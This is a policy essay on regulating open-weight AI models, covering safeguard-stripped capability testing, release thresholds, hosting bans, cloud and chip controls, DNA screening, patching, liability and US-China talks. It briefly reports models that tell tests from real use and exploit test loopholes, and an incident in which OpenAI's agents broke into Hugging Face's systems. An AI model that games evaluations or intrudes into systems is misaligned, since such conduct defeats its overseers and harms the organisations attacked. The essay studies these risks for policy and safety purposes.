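OpenAI's work on gpt-oss shows how much an ordinary test can miss. Wallace and colleagues report that the version meant for release scored zero on a biology test requiring long written answers because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's staff removed the refusals and trained the model further, it scored above the human expert baseline. A regulator who saw only the first result would not have learned what a determined user could get from the weights.

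MacCarthy considers the objection that reviewing open models is pointless because people can remove their safeguards, and replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, which is no reason to leave them out. This is a fair defence of adding safeguards, but testing safeguards that people can remove is still uninformative. Anthropic's framework has a similar gap because its assessments cover models "as deployed", taking active safeguards into account. That is the right approach for a closed model, but a regulator reviewing published weights would have to judge the most dangerous version that someone could realistically make.

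A test that assumes only ordinary users will attack the model is too weak, because one capable team can share its altered copy with everyone else. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker, from ordinary users with published jailbreaks to groups with resources similar to a developer's. OpenAI assumed a well-funded attacker who still could not train a comparable model from scratch. This is a sensible upper limit, because anyone who could train one would have little need for the published weights.

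Smaller developers can do part of this work. The developers of the Swiss model *Apertus 1.5* (2026) tested their release candidates with and without refusals for misuse, including chemical and biological weapons, and used the results to decide whether to release. They also gave outside evaluators early access. However, removing refusals reveals only what a model can already do. An attacker might also train it on hacking or biology, so a model close to a limit needs a fuller test like OpenAI's.

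Testers must also check whether a model's answers would work. MacCarthy describes a demonstration by the non-profit CivAI where a Chinese model without guardrails answered a question about making poliovirus. The demonstration, like the Financial Times' tests of altered models, shows only that the model complied, not that its instructions were correct.

Even a thorough test only estimates a model's capabilities. Tse and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. They also recommend a lower capability limit for open-weight models than for closed ones, because more people can alter published weights and use them in settings that no developer controls.

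Testing the altered version would also reward developers for more durable safeguards. Developers would get no credit for refusal training, because the testers would remove it. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data could lower a model's risk score if the missing knowledge was hard to restore. Tse and colleagues describe training certain abilities into separate modules that the developer withholds at release, although researchers have so far shown this only at small scale.

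### A release rule with numbers

Suppose a regulator wants to limit how much a published model can help with attacks on small organisations. It chooses a simulated company network like one the UK AI Security Institute used in December, with antivirus software on every machine. Testers remove the model's refusals, train it in hacking and record how often it completes the attack. The regulator then applies three bands, with numbers chosen here only for illustration:

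- Up to 20% of attempts: the developer may publish.
- Above 20% and up to 40%: the developer must delay publication while defenders use the model.
- Above 40%: the developer must withhold the weights, but may offer the model through a monitored service.

Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which would put it in the middle band. But ten attempts are too few for such a decision, because the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, which spans all three bands. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would narrow the range to about 21% to 40%. Kimi's successful runs cost $42 each. At that price, 100 attempts would cost about $4,200, which a company that can train such a model can easily afford. The institute also tested the model as Moonshot released it, and a version trained for attacks might do better.

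A delay is useful only if defenders can use the time. Against hacking, they can use the model to find flaws, fix them and distribute the updates. The regulator could tie the length of the delay to how long patches for important software take to reach users, instead of choosing a fixed period like Z.ai's two weeks.

In biology, by contrast, Anthropic worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. If that is right, a few weeks' delay would achieve almost nothing, and the regulator would usually have to choose between allowing publication and barring it.

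### A fixed limit or one that moves

The bands above are absolute, meaning they stay the same whatever other companies publish. A regulator could instead judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what is already available. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, because it could do little about the model after publishing it.

Suppose the best published model completes the simulated attack in 10% of attempts, and the regulator allows any release that adds no more than ten percentage points. Five developers then bring out models in turn:

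| Altered model's success rate | Decision under the fixed bands | Decision if each release may add ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Publish | Publish |
| 30% | Delay | Publish |
| 40% | Delay | Publish |
| 50% | Withhold | Publish |
| 60% | Withhold | Publish |

Under the moving limit, each release raises the baseline for the next. If the baseline starts at *s* and each release may add *d*, the permitted level after *n* releases is *s* + *nd*. Here that is 10 + 5 × 10 = 60%. The regulator has let the permitted success rate rise from 10% to 60% without deciding that 60% was acceptable.

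A fixed limit has the opposite fault of barring models that add little risk. If a foreign company has already published the 60% model, stopping a domestic developer from publishing a 50% one protects almost nobody, because attackers can download the better model. The ban still harms the domestic developer and its users.

A fixed limit with a narrow exception could combine the two. A developer could exceed the limit only to match, but not surpass, a model that anyone can already download. Companies under the rule could then never raise the level of danger above the limit, although companies outside it still could. Testers would have to compare costs and hardware as well as success rates, since a model that does as well as an existing one on much cheaper machines would give more people the same ability.

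Tse and colleagues instead suggest basing the limit partly on how well society can withstand an attack. Under their framework, a regulator could raise the limit when hospitals install security fixes faster or DNA suppliers screen orders more reliably, but not merely because a rival has published something dangerous. Resilience is harder to measure than a rival's score, but it is much more closely related to harm.

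The same paper also bases its precautions on how a model compares with closed models. Models that exceed the closed frontier get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while those well below it need only light measures. This saves effort on weak models but, like the EU's moving standard, could relax the rules for a model as closed models improve, even if it remains just as useful to attackers.

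Any comparison also depends on treating the models alike. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI altered gpt-oss to make it more harmful, but did not do the same to the DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba models they used as a baseline. They accept that this underestimated the rivals' worst-case abilities, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond them. They also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals. Counting closed models such as o3 in the baseline would loosen the limit, although the public can use those models only with the provider's safeguards.

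### The industry letter of July 2026

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3, American officials floated restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft's copy is dated 24 July, though some accounts date the letter to 27 July. Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the early signatories. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, while Anthropic did not sign. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

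The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. They argue that prohibition is the wrong response because open models spread the benefits of AI, lower its cost, prevent dependence on a few providers and let many people find and fix weaknesses. Closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot see.

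The letter supports evaluation and adversarial testing but opposes "premature restrictions", and it does not say what test result would justify keeping a model private. CEPA, an American think tank, sees three camps: those in the White House who reportedly want to ban Chinese open-weight models; Anthropic, which favours mandatory tests; and an industry that regards openness itself as a route to safety. CEPA finds only the ban indefensible and thinks the other two positions are fairly close.

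Both sides of the dispute have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and another signatory, Venice, sells access to models that don't refuse requests. Anthropic would gain customers if its free competitors disappeared. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic replies that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous abilities are a public good.

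### Do defenders need the most capable open models?

Supporters of open weights often cite Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. OpenAI (2026) has acknowledged that its models carried out the break-in. GLM-5.2 did help Hugging Face respond, but its role was narrower than some accounts imply. According to Hugging Face, its AI-based monitoring system had already detected the intrusion, and GLM-5.2 then helped reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so the analysis did not send the stolen passwords in those records outside the company.

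Brookings quotes a Hugging Face post naming Claude Opus and Fable as the closed models that refused much of the work. The incident supports the signatories on two points: defenders can need a model that no provider can block, and a closed developer can lose control of its own models. But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The incident also isn't a good argument for publishing models above a danger limit. GLM-5.2 was good enough to investigate an attack by some of the world's most capable models, but it was far behind the leading closed models at developing exploits, so a rule aimed at that skill might well have allowed its publication.

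Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, makes a broader case for defensive use. Billions of devices need protection, and their owners cannot all pay $200 a month for a leading closed model. Cheap local models could detect fraudulent emails, review logs and sort security alerts. DARPA, the US military's research agency, published the systems from its AI Cyber Challenge partly for this reason. However, these routine tasks seldom require a model that can break into a protected network on its own, so most models suited to them could pass the test.

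The signatories' stronger reply is that defenders must sometimes simulate an attack at full strength. A developer could give vetted security teams access to a model it withholds from everyone else. That would work for a large bank, but a small hospital might not know whom to ask, or might get approval only after the attack. Governments could reduce this problem by approving organisations in advance and paying for their access.

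This disagreement is largely about evidence. Researchers could measure how many software flaws defenders fix with a newly published model, how quickly users install the fixes, and how many of those flaws attackers exploit in the meantime. The results for hacking may not apply to biology, where defenders cannot distribute a vaccine as quickly as a software fix. Anthropic argues that such questions need rigorous tests before release, and that neither side should assume the answer.

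### Research and competition

Publication allows research that needs the weights themselves. It also lets outsiders check a developer's claims and repeat its tests, as Tse and colleagues point out. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

A ban on all Chinese models would have that effect, but a capability limit would leave researchers most models to study, and the graded access that Özcan and colleagues propose could let them study many of the others. Graded access would not fully replace publication, because a controlled environment may not allow every experiment and a developer that chooses its own researchers can exclude its critics. An independent body could choose the researchers instead, but whether society should accept any gatekeeper for scientific work is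 a question of values.

Stout argues that restrictions would give a few American companies a legally protected market. Companies kept investing in computing as free software spread. Linux became the basis of Android and much of the cloud, and companies made their money from other products. Brookings warns that if a few closed developers dominate, they may also capture their regulators.

Even if regulators applied the same test perfectly to open and closed models, the rule would still favour closed developers at the top of the market. A closed model that exceeded the limit could be released behind filters and identity checks, while an open one could not. The justification is that a closed developer can correct a mistake. A regulator could lessen the effect by exempting weaker models and paying for tests of small developers' models. The CNAS essay estimates that $60 million a year would fund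 a strong testing operation at CAISI.

Stout would prefer to control misuse through the companies that provide access to models, since they can see suspicious accounts and request patterns. This works well for catching large-scale copying of closed models, and it also works for hosted open models. But it does nothing about a criminal who runs a downloaded copy, which is what testing before publication is meant to address.

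Economists can study prices, investment and market shares to estimate how much a rule would reduce competition, but how much concentration of power people should accept in return for a lower risk of catastrophe is a value judgement.

### Poorer countries and foreign alternatives

Few countries can train a leading model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 study that found public cloud centres in only 39 countries, and centres with the processors used for AI in only 30. The United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China about 15%. For many other countries, downloading and adapting an open model is the most realistic way to build AI services without sending national data abroad.

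Many of the models these countries can afford to run are small and would fall well below a limit on weaponisable capabilities. The objection becomes stronger as small models improve, because a public service might eventually need a model whose programming skill also makes it dangerous. Poorer countries also have hospitals and power grids to protect, often with fewer security staff, so they would bear some of the harm from an unrestricted release. A test run by the US or the EU would give their governments no say in the limit, which raises a question of fairness.

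The displacement argument is that restrictions merely send people elsewhere. Schiffer, in Just Security, reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. On this argument, if American companies stopped publishing open models, universities, start-ups and governments would build on Chinese ones, and the United States would lose influence over technical standards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that restrictions without a supervised alternative can push activity into places nobody monitors.

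As evidence, the paper describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors. It also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff used forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade rules about things they can already obtain. They are weaker evidence about unpublished models, because an informal market cannot supply weights that only the developer holds, unless someone steals them.

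How strong the argument is therefore depends on which other models are available. If an American model only equals a Chinese model already online, withholding it loses American companies users and barely hinders attackers. The narrow exception would cover this case. If the American model would be the first with a certain ability that anyone could download, withholding it keeps that ability from the public until a foreign developer catches up. Recent lags in hacking ability have been four to seven months.

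International agreement could extend the period. Anthropic says tests would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Chinese scholars have proposed their own tiered system. MacCarthy would make passing the tests a condition of selling in the United States, to give China a reason to negotiate. Like the EU's rules, this condition would give little leverage over a developer that posts its model online for free.

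### Who has to prove what

Better tests would settle many of these disputes, but developers and regulators must decide before the evidence is complete. The industry letter favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Özcan and colleagues would open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. People who agree on every test result could still disagree about whether to release a model because they have different views on who should bear the burden of proof.

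Publication is irreversible, which favours caution. But while a model is withheld, researchers go without it and defenders may leave flaws unfixed that it would have found. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for a model that might help someone cause a pandemic, where a single error could kill millions of people. It is weaker for a model that is somewhat better at hacking than those already online, because defenders can use the same ability and recover from many of the attacks.

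## What can still be controlled after weights are public?

A government that fails to stop a release can still regulate the companies that distribute and run the model and those that sell materials for a weapon. It can also help potential victims protect themselves. These measures leave existing copies in circulation, but they affect other things an attacker may need: a download site, rented computers, synthetic DNA or a target with an unpatched flaw.

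### Making hosts remove listed models

Hosting sites mostly decide for themselves which models to delete. A law could instead require them to remove any model on an official list. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 similarly gives sites 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the person shown reports that they did not consent. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to act on reports of illegal content, but publishing a model like GLM-5.3 is generally legal, so a report would not oblige the site to delete it.

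MacCarthy would have hosts such as Hugging Face and the large cloud companies enforce a US ban on models that fail a safety test. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that published weights "are shared globally in minutes", so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that governments also ban guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images, although determined offenders still evade those bans. A banned model would end up on the dark web, where most companies and users would not look for it.

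Gun bans are a poor comparison for a ban on publicly released models because nobody can copy a confiscated gun. Bans on child abuse images are closer, but deleting one image spares the victim some harm even if other copies remain, whereas a single surviving copy of a model gives an attacker its full abilities. Most of the companies and users that a model ban would deter were never going to attack anyone, and some would have used the model for defence. The case for a ban therefore depends on stopping casual attackers who would give up if they could not easily find a copy.

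Peng's figure of "minutes" is right for small models but not for the largest. On a 100-megabit-per-second home connection, an eight-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per weight downloads in about 11 minutes, while Kimi K3 would take more than two and a half days. Even so, a government would usually be too late to stop copies from spreading. Users downloaded the full GLM-5.3 more than 94,000 times in its first five days, and CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 a month after that model's release.

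A site would also have to recognise a listed model. The simplest method is to check its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, but changing a single weight or compressing the model to fit a smaller computer produces a different fingerprint. To catch altered copies, sites would need to compare the weights themselves, which takes more work and can produce mistakes. Users could also avoid the regulated sites. In 2023, people spread Meta's leaked LLaMA model through BitTorrent, which lets users exchange pieces of a file directly. Alibaba also runs a large model-sharing site in China. MacCarthy accepts that facilities and companies outside US jurisdiction are the main obstacle to enforcement.

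### Checking who rents the computers

The largest models are easier to control when someone runs them than when someone downloads them. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up about 2,800 gigabytes. An H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill the memory of 35 processors. Cloud companies usually rent out machines with eight processors each, so a private copy needs five machines, which cost $80 an hour at $2 per processor. Many people could afford that for an afternoon, but they would need an account with a cloud company, which could refuse them.

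Khawam thinks export controls can still work at chokepoints, and cloud companies are a good candidate because they are few, identifiable and able to cut off a customer at any time. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department does not appear to have made the rule final. Under the proposal, a cloud company would have had to verify the identity of a foreign criminal who rented machines to run Kimi K3, but not report them, because the reporting duty covered only training. Neither requirement would have applied to American customers.

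The Commerce Department's power over cloud services is also uncertain. Its June 2026 order to Anthropic treated foreigners' use of a hosted model as an export, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged this in court. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warns that if existing law lets the department regulate remote access, the department's authority could extend to a wide range of dealings with foreigners that export controls have never covered. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. That measure targets Chinese access to computing power in general, not criminals who run a published model.

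Just Security objects that export controls on open models would make developers check their users' identities, "destroying the core of open access". This is a strong objection to checks on downloads, but checks on people who rent dozens of data-centre processors would affect far fewer users. A hospital could still run a model anonymously on its own machines, though researchers and start-ups that depend on rented computers would lose some privacy.

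Making cloud companies refuse to run listed models would be harder. A company that sells access to a model it hosts knows which model it is running and could easily comply. But companies that only rent out servers do not normally look at what customers do with them, and customers with medical or financial records pay partly for that privacy. A law could require customers to declare that they are not running a listed model. Criminals would lie, but the company could close their accounts for the false declaration without first proving an attack.

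Criminals can also use other people's accounts. In January 2025 Microsoft made public a lawsuit against a group it later named Storm-2139, which had used stolen customer credentials to access Microsoft's AI services and resold that access. Identity checks on new customers would not have stopped this, but monitoring for unusual use might have. Attackers can also rent computing power from a company in a country that doesn't require identity checks, or choose a model small enough to run on their own hardware.

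### Checks built into chips

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes letting weights circulate freely and building controls into the chips that run them. Its main mechanism is attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement identifying its hardware and the software running on it. A regulator could require a log of training runs, and chips could limit the computing power available to any job without a valid statement. A more ambitious design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), would put a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a casing that reveals tampering, to check whether the chip's work follows agreed rules.

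Some of the parts exist. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can prove to a customer that they are genuine and run approved software, and can hide a job's data from the cloud company. These features protect customers but do not enforce rules about which models they may run. FlexHEG is still a research proposal. *The Open-Weight Paradox* acknowledges that older chips and the difficulty of collecting attestations on a large scale would complicate any transition. Older chips would remain usable for years, so an attacker could buy them.

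These checks are also much better at detecting large training runs than the removal of safeguards. Training a large model to stop refusing can take no more computation than one H100 performs in two hours. A limit low enough to flag that job would also flag a vast number of harmless ones. The chip could check the weights against a list of banned models, but small changes to the weights would defeat a simple fingerprint here too. The chip also couldn't distinguish between someone using a model to break into a network and someone using it to test a network with the owner's permission.

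Civil-liberties groups have good reason to worry about chips that report on their users. A government that can see or block unapproved work could use the same power against journalists, dissidents or a rival company. In 1993 the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let officials with the keys decrypt them. Privacy advocates and technology companies opposed it, a researcher found a way to block the officials' access, and the government abandoned it.

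Foreign governments would also distrust a mechanism that Washington controlled. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed tracking exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Such a body could help verify an agreement between states about large data centres, but it would have little chance of detecting a small group with a few machines.

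### Screening DNA orders

Someone with instructions for making a virus might order synthetic DNA from a company that makes it to order. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. Screening works the same way whether the customer got the instructions from an altered open-weight model, a closed model or a textbook.

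Many large suppliers screen voluntarily, but governments have been slow to make it compulsory.

| Jurisdiction | Rules on screening |
|---|---|
| United States | A 2024 framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. |
| European Union | In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory. It needs the approval of the European Parliament and member governments. |
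| United Kingdom | The government published voluntary guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. |

The 2024 American framework didn't cover customers who paid with their own money, so they could choose a supplier that didn't screen. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would bind the suppliers instead. This is the better approach because there are far fewer suppliers than customers, and a regulator can test suppliers with fake orders.

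Such tests matter because suppliers that screen can still miss dangerous orders. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. The researchers ordered under cover of a plausible organisation, which a lone novice might lack, but the result shows that a supplier's promise to screen is weak evidence that it will stop dangerous orders.

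AI can also help people disguise an order. In 2025 Microsoft researchers and their collaborators reported that they had used open AI tools to redesign the sequences of known toxins, and that some screening programs missed many of the new versions. After their makers updated them, the programs caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. Suppliers could fix their screening centrally within months, but developers cannot do the same for weights they have already published.

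Screening does not cover every route to a weapon. Someone may obtain a natural sample of a microbe, make DNA with a machine in their own laboratory, or pursue a chemical weapon, which needs no DNA. A state can produce its own genetic material. Screening works best against novices and small groups, who are also the people a capable model is most likely to help.

### Patching before open-weight models catch up

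Closed models usually gain a new hacking ability several months before open-weight models do. Defenders can use that time to find flaws quickly, but fixing them takes longer. Using Claude Mythos Preview, defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, many more than the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software could handle in their spare time.

Installing the fixes has often been the slowest step. In March 2017 Microsoft released an update for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw against computers whose owners had not installed the update. According to Britain's National Audit Office, the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, and an estimated 19,000 appointments were cancelled. Open-weight models lag in hacking ability by more than two months, but a hospital may have scanners and other equipment that it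 cannot update without the manufacturer's help.

Governments could pay maintainers to review and fix flaws. They could also help hospitals and water companies replace equipment that no longer gets updates. Software makers such as Mozilla could keep the code of a security fix private until the update is ready to install. This could help prevent exploits like those in Lee's Firefox test, but it would make their work less open to outside review.

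Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to report a flaw once they learn that attackers are exploiting it. From December 2027, they must also provide security updates throughout a product's support period. Neither duty requires customers to install the updates, so automatic installation may help a small organisation more than another warning would.

Faster patching is the only measure here that works without finding the attacker or controlling the model, and it also protects against human hackers and attacks that use closed models. It doesn't stop an attacker who tricks an employee into giving up a password, or one who exploits a software flaw that nobody else has found. Well-funded states are the most likely to know of such flaws, but this could change as published models get better at finding them.

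### Liability for companies that distribute models

Existing law would often let a site that hosts a model avoid paying for an attack that used an altered model. Reformers could tie responsibility to what each company controls. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* describes who controls what. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. The host controls what it tells visitors about the model's origin, which security checks it runs and who can download the file. A company that builds the model into a product controls which data and tools the model can reach, which actions need human approval and what gets logged.

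For altered models, this would place the heaviest duty on businesses that sell access to them. Venice.ai, for example, could filter requests for malware and block customers who repeatedly send them. A law could make such a company liable if it took no reasonable precautions and a customer then used its service in an attack. A company that only hosts model files knows much less about how they are used, so a fairer rule would make it liable only if it ignored a specific warning about a dangerous model.

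*The Open-Weight Paradox* goes further and suggests liability for platforms that host models on hardware without attestation. That would be premature while so little hardware supports it. In the United States, Congress would probably also have to create an exception to Section 230's protection for websites. Section 230 is less likely to protect a company that runs the model itself, because the company's own computers produce the answers.

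Such liability would remove some easy access for people who cannot run a large model themselves. It would do little against a group that rents its own machines, and victims would still have to show which service the attacker used. A broad rule could also drive small hosts out of business and leave the market to companies with large legal departments. Exempting free, non-commercial distribution would reduce the burden on small hosts, but it would also exempt most people who upload altered copies.

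### Reporting attacks that used a model

California and the EU require some developers to report serious incidents, but victims and hosts see more of how people misuse published models than those developers do. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, hospitals, energy companies and other important organisations must give an early warning of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. A 2022 US law will require similar reports within 72 hours once the detailed rules take effect. Neither law requires the victim to say whether an AI model was involved.

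Governments could add that question and require hosts to report customers who appear to be planning an attack. Unlike the hosted model in the LAMEHUG attacks, an attacker's private copy may leave no trace on the victim's network, so many victims would have to answer "unknown" and the reports would undercount private use. They would still help regulators judge whether published models are causing more attacks. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) tries to anticipate such evidence by making nine testable predictions about how the first major attack might happen.

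### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Most of these measures are weaker if attackers can use a company in another country. The United States and China matter most here, because the open-weight models that are best at hacking come from China and American companies run many of the world's hosting and cloud services. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI.

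The US-China agreement has few details so far. Before the next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides would share testing methods and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, which incidents qualified or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, cited in the article, compares the channel with Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow and warns that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

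Bessent described alerts about a serious incident involving a country's own models, but it is also unclear how this would apply to open-weight models. If a criminal in a third country used an altered copy of Kimi K3 against an American power company, the model would be Chinese, but Beijing might know less about the attack than the victim did and could not withdraw the copy. An alert would be more useful if Chinese testers found a dangerous new ability in a model before its weights were published. Bessent included pre-release checks of advanced systems in the American agenda for the talks, but China's public summary did not mention them.

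When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to prevent AI security risks, while Trump opposed global rules that could stifle the technology. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This agreement doesn't restrict what companies publish. AsiaOne reports that Bessent considered American companies' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

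MacCarthy is more hopeful, because the two countries' police already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scam centres. Both governments want to prevent a pandemic, and neither gains from criminals attacking its hospitals. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges that don't reveal sensitive details, though distrust may get in the way. A shared test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons would be a sensible first step, since each government could apply it to its own companies and neither would lose much commercially.

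### A novice, a criminal group and a state

The measures differ most in which attackers they could stop. The ratings below are judgements based on how each measure works, because there is little direct evidence of how most of them affect real attackers.

| Measure | Lone novice | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing listed models from hosting sites | Some effect, by making copies harder to find | Short delay | None |
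| Customer checks by cloud companies | Strong for the largest models, none for those that run on a laptop | Some effect, though stolen accounts get around them | Very little |
| Checks built into chips | Little | Little until most chips have them | Little, except to verify an agreement between states |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Strong if nearly all suppliers take part | Moderate | Very little |
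| Faster patching | Strong against known flaws | Strong against known flaws | Partial |
| Liability for commercial distributors | Some effect, by reducing easy paid access | Little | None |
| US-China cooperation | Only if it prevents or delays a release | Only if it prevents or delays a release, or helps police | Some effect on the two governments themselves |

Incident reporting isn't in the table because it stops nobody directly. Its value is in showing governments which of the other measures they need.

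A novice depends on other people at almost every step, so several modest obstacles can add up. Someone who wants to use Kimi K3 may have to find a copy, rent 40 processors and get the model running before they can attack anyone. A criminal group can divide this work among its members and do it only once, then reuse the same copy and rented machines. Controls on access therefore mostly raise a group's costs, while patching can make each attack less likely to succeed.

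A capable state can buy or build its own computers and laboratories, and may train its own models. Restricting a published model barely affects such a state, so potential victims have to rely on strong defences, diplomacy and the threat of retaliation.
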